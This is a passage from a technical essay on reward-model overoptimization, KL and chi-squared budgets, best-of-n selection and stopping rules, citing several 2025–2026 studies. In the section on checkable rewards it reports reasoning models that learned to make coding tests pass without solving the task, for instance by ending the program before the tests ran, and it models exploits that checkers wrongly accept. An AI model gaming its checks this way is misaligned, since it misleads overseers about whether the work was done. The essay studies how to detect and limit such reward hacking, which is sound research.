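The proof again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using the fact that 1 + χ² is the average squared value of π(y)/π₀(y) under the base policy. Bakshi and Bose tighten the result by ignoring any error that is the same for every response. They show that the proxy gain and the gold gain differ by at most σ_e√χ², where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors under the base policy.

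The heavy-tailed example shows the difference from KL.

| Error t | KL | χ² | σ_e | σ_e√χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 9.8 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.082 nats | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The true gap between proxy and gold gains is about 1 point in every row, and the χ² bound is exact. KL falls from row to row, so anyone judging risk by KL would conclude that the policies are becoming safer.

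KL does limit the gap if all the errors lie within a range of width R, in which case the gap can't exceed R√(K/2). In the bottom row, where the range is 1,000 points, this gives a limit of 80 points, which is correct but useless. The KL bound depends on the largest error anywhere, while the χ² bound depends only on the average squared error under the base policy. But if the probability of an error above t fell like 1/t² instead of 1/t³, that average would be infinite and the χ² bound would give no protection either.

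### What a chi-squared penalty changes

Subtracting (λ/2)χ² from the proxy reward, in place of λ times KL, leads to a different best policy:

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/λ)

Here r is the proxy reward and c is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability rises linearly with its proxy reward, whereas tilting makes it rise exponentially. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the χ² penalty makes a response at most 11 times as likely as before, while tilting at the same λ can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

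Huang, Zhan and colleagues show why this matters when comparisons are scarce, using an example with four responses in which the proxy confuses a rare excellent response with a rare terrible one.

| Response | Base probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent but rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrible but rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

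If annotators compare ten random pairs, there is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears, in which case the data cannot correct the mistake. The base policy has an average gold reward of 0.30. With the best λ, tilting reaches only about 0.34, because any λ small enough to strongly favor the safe response also favors the terrible one. The best χ² penalty reaches 0.42. The resulting policy still overuses the terrible response but gives the safe one a probability of 0.83.

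The researchers turned the idea into a direct preference method called χPO. It replaces DPO's log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y), with z + log z, which amounts to penalizing both χ² and KL. They tested both methods on Reddit summaries using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
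| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much harder to ruin with a bad choice of λ or too much training. Its advantage at the best setting is tiny, though, and well within the margin of error. It also got worse after four passes at λ = 0.05. At the same λ, χPO stayed much closer to the base policy in KL, so part of its advantage may come simply from moving less. The table can't show whether χPO would still win at the same KL.

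### Separating caution from computation

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to best-of-n. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so 1 + χ² is at most n. If ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base policy, the average error on the selected responses is at most ε√n. This limit is 32ε at n = 1,000, a KL of 5.9 nats, and 245ε at n = 60,000, a KL of 10 nats. Each extra nat multiplies the limit by about 1.6.

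This harm has to be weighed against the benefit of drawing more good responses. That benefit depends on coverage, C, which is 1 + χ² for the policy one would like to match. C is small if the base policy already writes good responses fairly often. If rewards lie between 0 and R, best-of-n falls short of the desired policy by at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The best n is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3), so halving the proxy's error justifies about 1.6 times as many responses, or about half a nat more KL. This calculation doesn't include the price of computation. However, the formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary proxies may do well at a much larger n.

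Even with the best n, best-of-n can have a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that increasing n finds better responses but also relaxes the only restraint on exploiting the proxy.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses a separate setting for each job. The algorithm draws n responses from the base policy and uses their proxy rewards to estimate the cutoff c in the χ² formula. It then draws new responses, accepts each with probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − c), and returns the first it accepts. λ determines which policy the algorithm approximates, and n determines how closely. Once n is large enough, drawing more responses barely changes the result.

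With a suitable λ, this method achieves the lowest possible shortfall, up to a constant. The right λ is proportional to ε/√C, so it depends on the proxy's accuracy and the base policy's coverage, while the available computation determines n. This safer method needs somewhat more computation, since its n grows like 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3), so it is hard to explain the restraint on the policy as a way to save computation.

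In a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n became less accurate at large n while the pessimistic method did not. The guarantee still allows a decline with n if performance starts above the guaranteed level. Developers also don't know ε or C for a new prompt, so they still have to tune λ.

Aminian and colleagues study a simpler compromise, soft best-of-n, which samples one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/λ). They report that the added randomness reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

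### Does chi-squared help in practice?

Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments are the most direct challenge to the practical value of χ². They ran their planner with exponential weights and with χ² weights, and the two gave similar true returns at equal KL. χ² weights helped mainly by moving the planner less, which a larger KL penalty could also do. This is consistent with the theory, because the inequality covers the worst possible errors and real reward models may have milder ones.

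How far the planner moved mattered more. Bakshi and Bose prove that if the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the χ² policy with the best worst-case gain is the one where λ√χ² = σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the proxy's own scores, no amount of movement can guarantee a gain. To estimate σ, they ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by true return and counted how often the reward model ranked them the same way.

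| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Open a drawer | Slide a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Exponential weights, small fixed λ | 262 | 356 | 504 | 436 |
| χ² weights, small fixed λ | 485 | 448 | 538 | 360 |
| χ² weights, λ set from 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 959 |

Both χ² rows use the average of five reward models, while the exponential row uses one. Setting λ from the ranked pairs greatly improved results on the drawer and plate tasks, where a small fixed λ had failed badly, but it was too cautious on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On three of the four tasks, the imitation policy did better without any optimization against the reward model.

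The rankings came from the simulator, which a developer working outside a simulation wouldn't have. When the person who had labeled the training data ranked the 100 pairs instead, the method relied too heavily on the reward model, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. The reward model had probably learned some of that person's mistakes, so the same person's rankings couldn't reveal them. After a correction for the many pairs the person had called ties, the robot again opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

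### Average accuracy isn't enough

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance from the base policy can't by itself establish how vulnerable a policy is. A small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that the base policy already produces occasionally, and a large change can stay among responses that the proxy scores correctly. This complicates the simplest version of the proxy-reliability rationale, in which a proxy is accurate near the base policy and less accurate further away. Wahi's paper presents a framework and no new language-model experiments, but the robot results support the point.

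One of Bakshi and Bose's reward models agreed with 88% of held-out comparisons for the drawer task, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with true return across the plans the planner was choosing between. Another, trained on 300 human comparisons, reached 97% held-out accuracy, the highest of any they trained. When the planner optimized hard against it, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

Heavy tails make average accuracy even less informative. Suppose one proxy is wrong by 0.1 points on every response, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Another is perfect except for one response in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. Both have an average squared error of 0.01. With a KL budget of 0.082 nats, the first proxy can overstate the policy's improvement by at most 0.04 points, while the second can overstate it by 1 point.

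The proxy-reliability rationale therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the proxy has no large errors on responses that optimization could make common, including ones that are extremely rare under the base policy. KL is a reasonable budget when errors grow gradually with distance from the base policy and have light tails, as they may for many current reward models, but it is a poor one when even a single rare response has a huge error.

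Aminian and colleagues use a measure of error that can tell the two proxies apart:

(1/τ) log(average of exp(τe²) under π₀)

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average squared error, and as τ grows, it approaches the largest squared error. The first proxy scores 0.01 at every τ, while the second scores about 22 at τ = 0.001. This measure is hard to estimate because a developer would have to check about a million responses from the base policy to find the one bad score. Yet a policy only 0.082 nats away could produce that response once in every hundred samples.

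## Choosing a KL budget in practice

The right KL budget depends on errors in the proxy that nobody has found yet, so developers can't calculate it in advance, but they can measure it at least roughly in four steps.

1. Optimize against the proxy at several strengths, and have a trusted judge score a sample of responses at each KL divergence.
2. Work out the largest KL divergence that the available computation allows.
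3. If the judge's scores peak before that point, locate the peak and use K* as the budget.
4. If the scores are still rising at that point, use the largest affordable KL.

The KL budget is the smaller of the KL at which gold reward peaks and the largest KL that the available compute allows. Suppose gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 5 nats, which takes about 400 responses per question. A chatbot that can generate only 20 responses per question has to stop at 2 nats, so compute limits its budget. A team with a handful of important questions might be able to generate 10,000 responses for each, or 8.2 nats, but it should still stop at 5 because gold reward peaks there.

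This rule assumes a fixed amount of compute. If the developer instead weighs the compute each nat requires against quality, the best budget is lower than either limit. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best budget was 2 nats, although gold reward peaked at 8 nats.

### Testing for a peak with a small trusted sample

The judge can be a person, a program that checks answers, or a model too expensive to use throughout training. It shouldn't share the proxy's mistakes, so the people who labelled the proxy's training data should be used only if no one else is available.

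For best-of-n, one pool of responses per prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve. The judge needs to score only the winners at a few values of n, such as 1, 8, 64, 512 and 8,192, so each prompt needs at most five labels.

The number of prompts is a bigger problem. The earlier curve with α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 peaks at a gold reward of 0.60 at 4 nats and falls by 0.10 by 8 nats (n = 8,192). If the difference in gold reward between the responses selected at these two budgets has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, it takes about 400 prompts for that fall to be twice its standard error. At n = 1,024 the fall from the peak is only 0.03, and detecting it would take about 5,000 prompts. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a large decline but not to locate the peak precisely. Because the curve is flat near its peak, a small error in the budget lowers the gold reward only slightly.

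Some tasks have no useful KL budget. Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against √KL for their robot planner, whose KL could reach at most 5.5 nats, when it put all its weight on one of 256 plans. True return peaked at about 1.4 and 1.0 nats for the two simulated walking robots. With 500 labels, return fell from the start on opening a drawer and sliding a plate, but kept rising on approaching a window handle and opening the window. On the drawer task, optimization only began to help at around 1,200 labelled comparisons, so the best budget below that number was zero.

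### HedgeTune finds the peak by solving an equation

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a more systematic way to find the peak. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so this doesn't change which response wins. The winner's percentile has probability density nu^(n−1). If r(u) is the average gold reward of responses at percentile u, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

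G(n) = ∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At a peak, the slope is zero:

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 15 the boundary is 0.935, so a slight increase in n moves probability from the bottom 93.5% of responses to the top 6.5%. At the peak, this shift does not change the average gold reward.

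The algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, estimates r(u), and solves the equation numerically. Suppose r(u) = u − 0.5u^100. The proxy ranks most responses correctly, but gold reward is highest around the 96th percentile, and the response with the very highest proxy score is no better than a median one. The integral then gives

G(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 100)

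| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | positive |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.78 | positive |
| 15 | 1.8 | 0.87 | almost zero |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.79 | negative |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.54 | negative |

The slope is positive at n = 4 and negative at n = 64, so a peak lies between them. The slope at the midpoint, 34, is negative, which narrows the range to 4–34. Three more halvings narrow it to 15.25–19, and the peak is at n = 15.3. The best whole-number n is 15, and K* is about 1.8 nats.

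Gold scores for random responses may not be enough to estimate r(u) at the high proxy scores that matter. Out of 2,000 random responses, about 130 fall in the top 6.5% by proxy score, which is plenty if the peak is near n = 15. If the peak is near n = 1,000, only the top 0.1% matters, and the sample would contain about two such responses. It's better to collect gold scores for extra responses that have high proxy scores, then reweight them to match their true frequency.

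### How many peaks can there be?

Solving for a zero slope works only if the solution is the peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that guarantees this for any bounded gold reward. Under the theorem, the curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

The theorem has two conditions on the optimizer. Strengthening the setting must raise the probability of higher proxy scores relative to lower ones throughout the ranking, and the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting must increase with the proxy score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. Going from n = 10 to n = 20 multiplies the density at proxy-score quantile u by 2u^10, and the derivative is 1/n + log u, both of which increase with u.

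However, these conditions aren't enough. If we add 0.5u^10,000 to the gold reward in the example, so that about the top 0.01% of responses really are excellent, gold reward still peaks at n = 15 (0.87) and falls to 0.59 near n = 1,000, but then it rises again, reaching 0.88 at n = 30,000. Gold reward therefore has two turning points even though it is bounded. The proof counts a function's sign changes with n held fixed, but that function also changes with n.

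A slightly weaker result does hold. Integration by parts turns the slope of G into

∫ r′(u) u^n (−log u) du

and a standard theorem implies that this changes sign no more often than r′(u) does. So if gold reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy percentile increases, the curve has at most one peak. Developers should plot r(u) before relying on HedgeTune. If they start the search in the wrong range in the modified example, it will return the trough near n = 1,000.

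Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the gold reward equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy score rose. HedgeTune found the n at which gold reward peaked. Khalaf and colleagues also studied trained proxies with 44 million parameters, using data from Coste and colleagues, and found good settings for these with an ordinary hyperparameter search. For some of these proxies, gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was the base policy.

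### Choosing the temperature for soft best-of-n

In soft best-of-n, λ acts as a temperature. A high λ makes the choice among the n responses nearly random, and a λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. By raising λ, the developer can draw many responses and still stay close to the base policy.

As n grows, the result approaches exponential tilting, for which there is an exact test of whether λ is too high or too low. Differentiating the tilted policy's average gold reward with respect to 1/λ gives

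the covariance of gold and proxy reward under the tilted policy

Lowering λ raises gold reward as long as this covariance is positive, and K* is the KL at which the covariance reaches zero. An earlier section suggested that gold reward might peak where the proxy stops ranking the policy's own responses correctly. This is exactly right for exponential tilting if ranking is measured by covariance.

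In the three-response example, keep the proxy rewards of A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and let their gold rewards be 0, 1 and 0.5, so that the proxy overrates C.

| λ | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.498 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.556 | 0.070 |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.572 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.563 | −0.030 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 0.513 | −0.012 |

A developer can run this test without knowing the whole curve. They collect gold scores for some of the policy's current responses and check whether, among responses to the same prompt, those with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher gold scores.

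Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate the best temperature in a model simple enough to solve. A base model's answers to a numerical question have a Gaussian distribution with variance s². A judge scores each answer by minus its squared distance from a preferred value, which may be wrong. If the answers are correct on average and the judge's preferred value is off by Δ, their formula for choosing among k answers reduces to

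best λ ≈ 4(1 − 2/k)(s² + Δ²)

The approximation is valid only when λ is large, that is, for poor judges. With unlimited answers, the exact best λ is 4Δ² − 2s², or zero if that is negative. The table uses s = 1, so a random answer has an average squared error of 1.

| Judge's error Δ | Best λ | KL at the best λ (nats) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no limit | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
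| 2 | 14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The best KL budget shrinks rapidly as the proxy gets worse, although the calculation doesn't account for compute use.

To see whether real models behave similarly, Halder and Pehlevan had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer grade-school math problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge, with either a short or a more detailed prompt. The detailed prompt made it a better judge and lowered the best λ. The policy and the judge's size stayed the same, so the change in the best λ is hard to attribute to computation. They describe these tests as qualitative.

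Aminian and colleagues compared two reward models of similar size, a strong one with 8 billion parameters and a weak one with 7 billion. Performance fell at large n only with the weak one, and soft selection reduced the fall. They also prove a bound on how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best possible policy. The bound has three terms. The first shrinks as n grows. The second is λ log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of giving the best response. If p is 1%, this term is 4.6λ. Lowering λ reduces the second term but raises the third, which depends on the proxy's largest errors, so an intermediate λ can give the best guarantee.

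### No single temperature suits every error

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. At each decision, a policy used camera images and written instructions to propose 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers added three kinds of error to this simulator. The table gives the share of 600 episodes in which the robot finished its task safely, then the share with a safety violation. The values of λ are multiples of the typical spread of scores.

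| Error in the simulator | Highest score wins | Soft selection | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 1/16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 1/8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 1/2 |

Without any selection, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of episodes and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. Very soft selection, at λ = 2, lost most of the improvement over this baseline. No single λ was best for both measures under every type of error, so a λ tuned for one type of error could be wrong for another. The improvements are also modest, and a difference of 4 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes were independent.

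The accurate simulator's score was still a proxy for finishing the task safely, because it covered only the next five control steps. Always choosing the highest-scoring sequence under this simulator led to safe completion in 49.8% of episodes, no better than soft selection with some of the flawed simulators.

### Stopping early from a bound on the proxy's error

Sometimes a developer can't measure the gold curve but can estimate how wrong the proxy might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) derives a stopping rule for this case. In its analysis, a policy is a point in a high-dimensional space, with coordinates given by how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and θ is the angle between the proxy and gold directions.

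At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. If the current step is at an angle φ to the proxy direction, and θ is the angle between the proxy and gold directions, then the step's angle to the gold direction is at most φ + θ. Gold reward cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90°.

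Under this rule, training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. If θ is at most 30°, training can continue until the rate has fallen by half. If θ could be as large as 60°, training has to stop once the rate has fallen by 13%. The rule needs only an upper limit on θ, but it can lose a lot of gold reward when the errors are less harmful than the worst case. The researchers tested it in small artificial environments rather than on language models.

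Bakshi and Bose's rule for setting λ, λ√χ² = σ, has a similar interpretation. The left side is the rate at which proxy reward increases with √χ², and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's errors, so the planner should stop when the rate falls to σ. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true return across the planner's own proposals, the stopping rate is √(1 − ρ²) times the initial rate. This factor equals sin θ, where cos θ = ρ.

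They estimate ρ from the share c of ranked pairs that the proxy orders correctly, using the earlier accuracy formula in reverse:

ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2))

If the proxy gets 70 of 100 pairs right, ρ is 0.59 and the planner stops when the rate has fallen to 81% of its initial value. If the proxy gets 80 right, the planner continues until the rate has fallen to 59%. But 100 pairs is a small sample, and one standard error either side of 70 gives a ρ between 0.47 and 0.70. Using the lower end reduces the risk of a loss but gives up some of the gain. The calibrated rule was already too cautious on the window task, where more optimization helped.

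Both rules measure distance in units other than nats, but a developer can get a KL budget from either one by recording the KL divergence at which it stops optimization.

### When computation sets the limit

For best-of-n, reaching a KL of K nats takes about e^(K+1) responses, so each extra nat multiplies the cost by about 2.7. The table assumes a made-up price of a tenth of a cent per response and the earlier gold curve with α = 0.6 and β = 0.10.

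| KL (nats) | Responses per question | Price per question | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | $0.02 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 148 | $0.15 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1,097 | $1.10 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 8,103 | $8.10 | 0.90 |
| 9 (the peak) | 22,026 | $22.03 | 0.90 |

Stopping at 4 nats reaches 89% of the peak's height with less than 1% of the computation needed to reach the peak. Few products would go much further, so with a reasonably good proxy, computation will often limit best-of-n before overoptimization does. Cheaper computation changes this slowly, because halving its price adds only 0.7 nats to the KL that the same spending can reach.

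The WebGPT team at OpenAI chose n this way in 2021. They compared combinations of model size and n, and selected those that used computation efficiently when answering questions.

| Policy size | n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.6 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.8 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3.2 |

The largest policy received the largest KL budget, although each of its responses takes the most computation. This doesn't contradict the earlier prediction that the budget shrinks for larger policies when computation is the only limit, because that prediction held the price of computation and everything else fixed, while here the total computation available also rose. Computation per answer, roughly measured as parameters times responses, was about 3,700 times higher for the largest policy than for the smallest. A team with that much computation available gets more from increasing both model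 size and n than from increasing either alone.

PPO uses compute to increase a policy's KL divergence only once, during training, so the amount of KL worth training for depends on how many questions the policy will answer. A one-off task may not justify any training, while a service with millions of users can spread the training compute over so many answers that K* becomes the only limit that matters.

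### Distilling best-of-n into a policy

Developers can also train a policy to imitate the samples that best-of-n selects. Aminian and colleagues list several methods for doing this and note that Llama 2's developers used best-of-n outputs for further training.

Suppose a developer generates 64 responses to each of 10,000 training prompts, or 640,000 in all. If the new policy matches best-of-64 with a single response, it saves 63 responses per answer. After about 10,000 answers, it has saved as many responses as the developer generated for training. This estimate leaves out the computation used by the training itself.

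Distillation can also remove the exponential growth in the number of responses needed. If a policy perfectly imitates best-of-2, taking the better of two of its responses is equivalent to best-of-4 from the base policy, and distilling again makes best-of-8 possible with two more responses. After 16 rounds, the policy matches best-of-65,536, at about 10.1 nats, using only 32 responses per training prompt. Each round adds roughly 0.7 nats and takes the same number of responses. Real distillation is imperfect and its errors would build up, but the example shows that the exponential growth comes from the search method rather than from KL divergence itself.

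Training a policy to imitate best-of-n weakens the compute argument for a small KL budget when the policy is heavily used, but it doesn't make the proxy more reliable. A perfect copy of best-of-65,536 has the same gold reward as the original, including any decline past the optimal budget K*. Reaching 10 nats with less compute per response mainly makes it easier to overshoot K*.

### Do checkable rewards need a KL limit?

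Mathematics and code offer a way to test the two rationales, because a program can check the answer. If KL limits exist because learned proxies are unreliable, the limits should matter much less in these domains.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for such tasks, but for different reasons. In their 2025 paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a learned reward model is accurate only near the policy that produced its training data, whereas a rule-based checker doesn't have this problem. They add that removing the penalty saves memory and computation.

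DAPO, a paper also from 2025 that describes an open system for training reasoning models, gives another reason for removing the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so limiting that movement is unnecessary. The paper separately chooses a rule-based reward to avoid reward hacking, which fits the reliability account, but it doesn't present this as the reason for removing the penalty.

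ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, kept the KL penalty during more than 2,000 steps of training on tasks with checkable answers, to keep training stable and responses varied and to avoid overfitting to misleading rewards. Its developers pointed out that their starting model could already reason coherently, unlike the untrained base models in many projects without a penalty. Over time the penalty began to dominate the loss and progress slowed, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one. With these resets, the penalty mainly controls how quickly the policy moves and no longer limits its total distance from the original model.

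Practice still varied going into 2026. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes adjusting the KL penalty by subject and notes that a weak penalty or none often works better for mathematics.

These choices are only moderate evidence for the reliability account. The penalty requires a second copy of the model to calculate the base policy's probabilities. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the size used for DAPO, that copy takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A team might drop the penalty only to save this memory, which is needed to measure KL, whether or not moving away from the base policy itself takes many resources. Conversely, a team may keep the penalty for stability while fully trusting its checker. Computation also remains limited, because every run has a maximum number of training steps.

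Checkers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) describes models that learned to make coding tests pass without solving the task, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Khattar and colleagues cite work on code in which wrong programs that passed the tests limited the benefit of drawing more samples.

An example shows what a KL limit can do about wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes such a wrong answer 0.01% of the time. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

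| Policy | Reward | Wrong answers among those accepted | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Tilted policy as λ approaches 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| Always uses the exploit | 1 | 100% | 9.2 |

Tilting multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the exploit stays rare however small λ is. Without a penalty, the last two policies earn the same reward from the checker, and training could end at either one. Even a tiny penalty can therefore be useful, because it favors the policy nearest the base among those with equal reward. A hard budget of 3 nats would allow the exploit in at most 17% of answers.

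The cleanest test would train the same policy on the same problems with checkers of different accuracy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, ran a similar test, but reweighted a model's answers instead of training it. A 7-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice science questions, and an artificial proxy picked the right answer at an accuracy the researchers set. They used 200 questions with known answers to choose the weight on the proxy (the inverse of λ), then tested that weight on 4,041 others. Each question had at most five possible answers, so they could calculate the tilted policy exactly, with the same computation at every setting.

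Once the proxy's accuracy dropped to 40%, about the rate for random guessing on these questions, the best weight on it and the best KL budget were both zero. Only the proxy's accuracy varied, so computation can't explain the change. This result supports the reliability account more strongly than training teams' choices do, though it covers only short answers from a fixed list.

### Signs of a wrong budget

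| What the developer sees | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores rise while trusted scores level off or fall | The policy has passed K* | Go back to an earlier checkpoint or a smaller n |
| Among current responses to a prompt, higher proxy scores no longer go with higher trusted scores | The policy is at or past K* | Stop, or label these responses and retrain the proxy |
| Best-of-n does worse than a single response | The useful budget is close to zero | Collect more comparisons before optimizing |
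| Trusted scores are still rising at the limit | The budget is too small | Raise it if there is computation to spare |
| Doubling n makes no measurable difference to trusted scores | Extra computation is buying nothing | Halve n |
| A new reward model gives a very different KL at the same λ | The scale of the rewards has changed | Adjust λ to restore the intended KL, then test again |
| Two independent judges disagree about where the peak is | At least one judge has a bias | Have people compare the responses |

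The first sign of overoptimization can be clear on one task and invisible in an average. Khattar and colleagues' robot, given noisy object positions, handed over a can of soda safely in 50% of episodes at n = 5 but in only 10% at n = 75. Yet across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, safe completion rose slightly, from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that a larger n was safe. It's worth plotting a separate curve for each important type of task, and setting a different budget for each type if the peaks are far apart.

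A safety filter that relies on the same proxy won't catch the problem. Khattar and colleagues removed every action that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, because the wider search found more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

Overoptimization doesn't show up consistently in the proxy's own scores either. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task with synthetic labels, harder optimization raised the proxy's estimate for the whole episode while the true return fell. On the plate task, both fell. The researchers think that in the drawer task the planner reached situations the proxy scored too highly, and that in the plate task it kept choosing plans that looked good only at the moment of planning.

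On the drawer task, subtracting the disagreement among five reward models raised the return under hard optimization from 504 to 801, but on the plate task it didn't help. Using half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behavior raised the return to 834. If K* is too low to be useful, a developer may therefore gain more by labelling optimized responses than by searching for a better λ. After retraining, the developer can use the rule that the budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons to choose a new starting point, but still has to measure the curve again.
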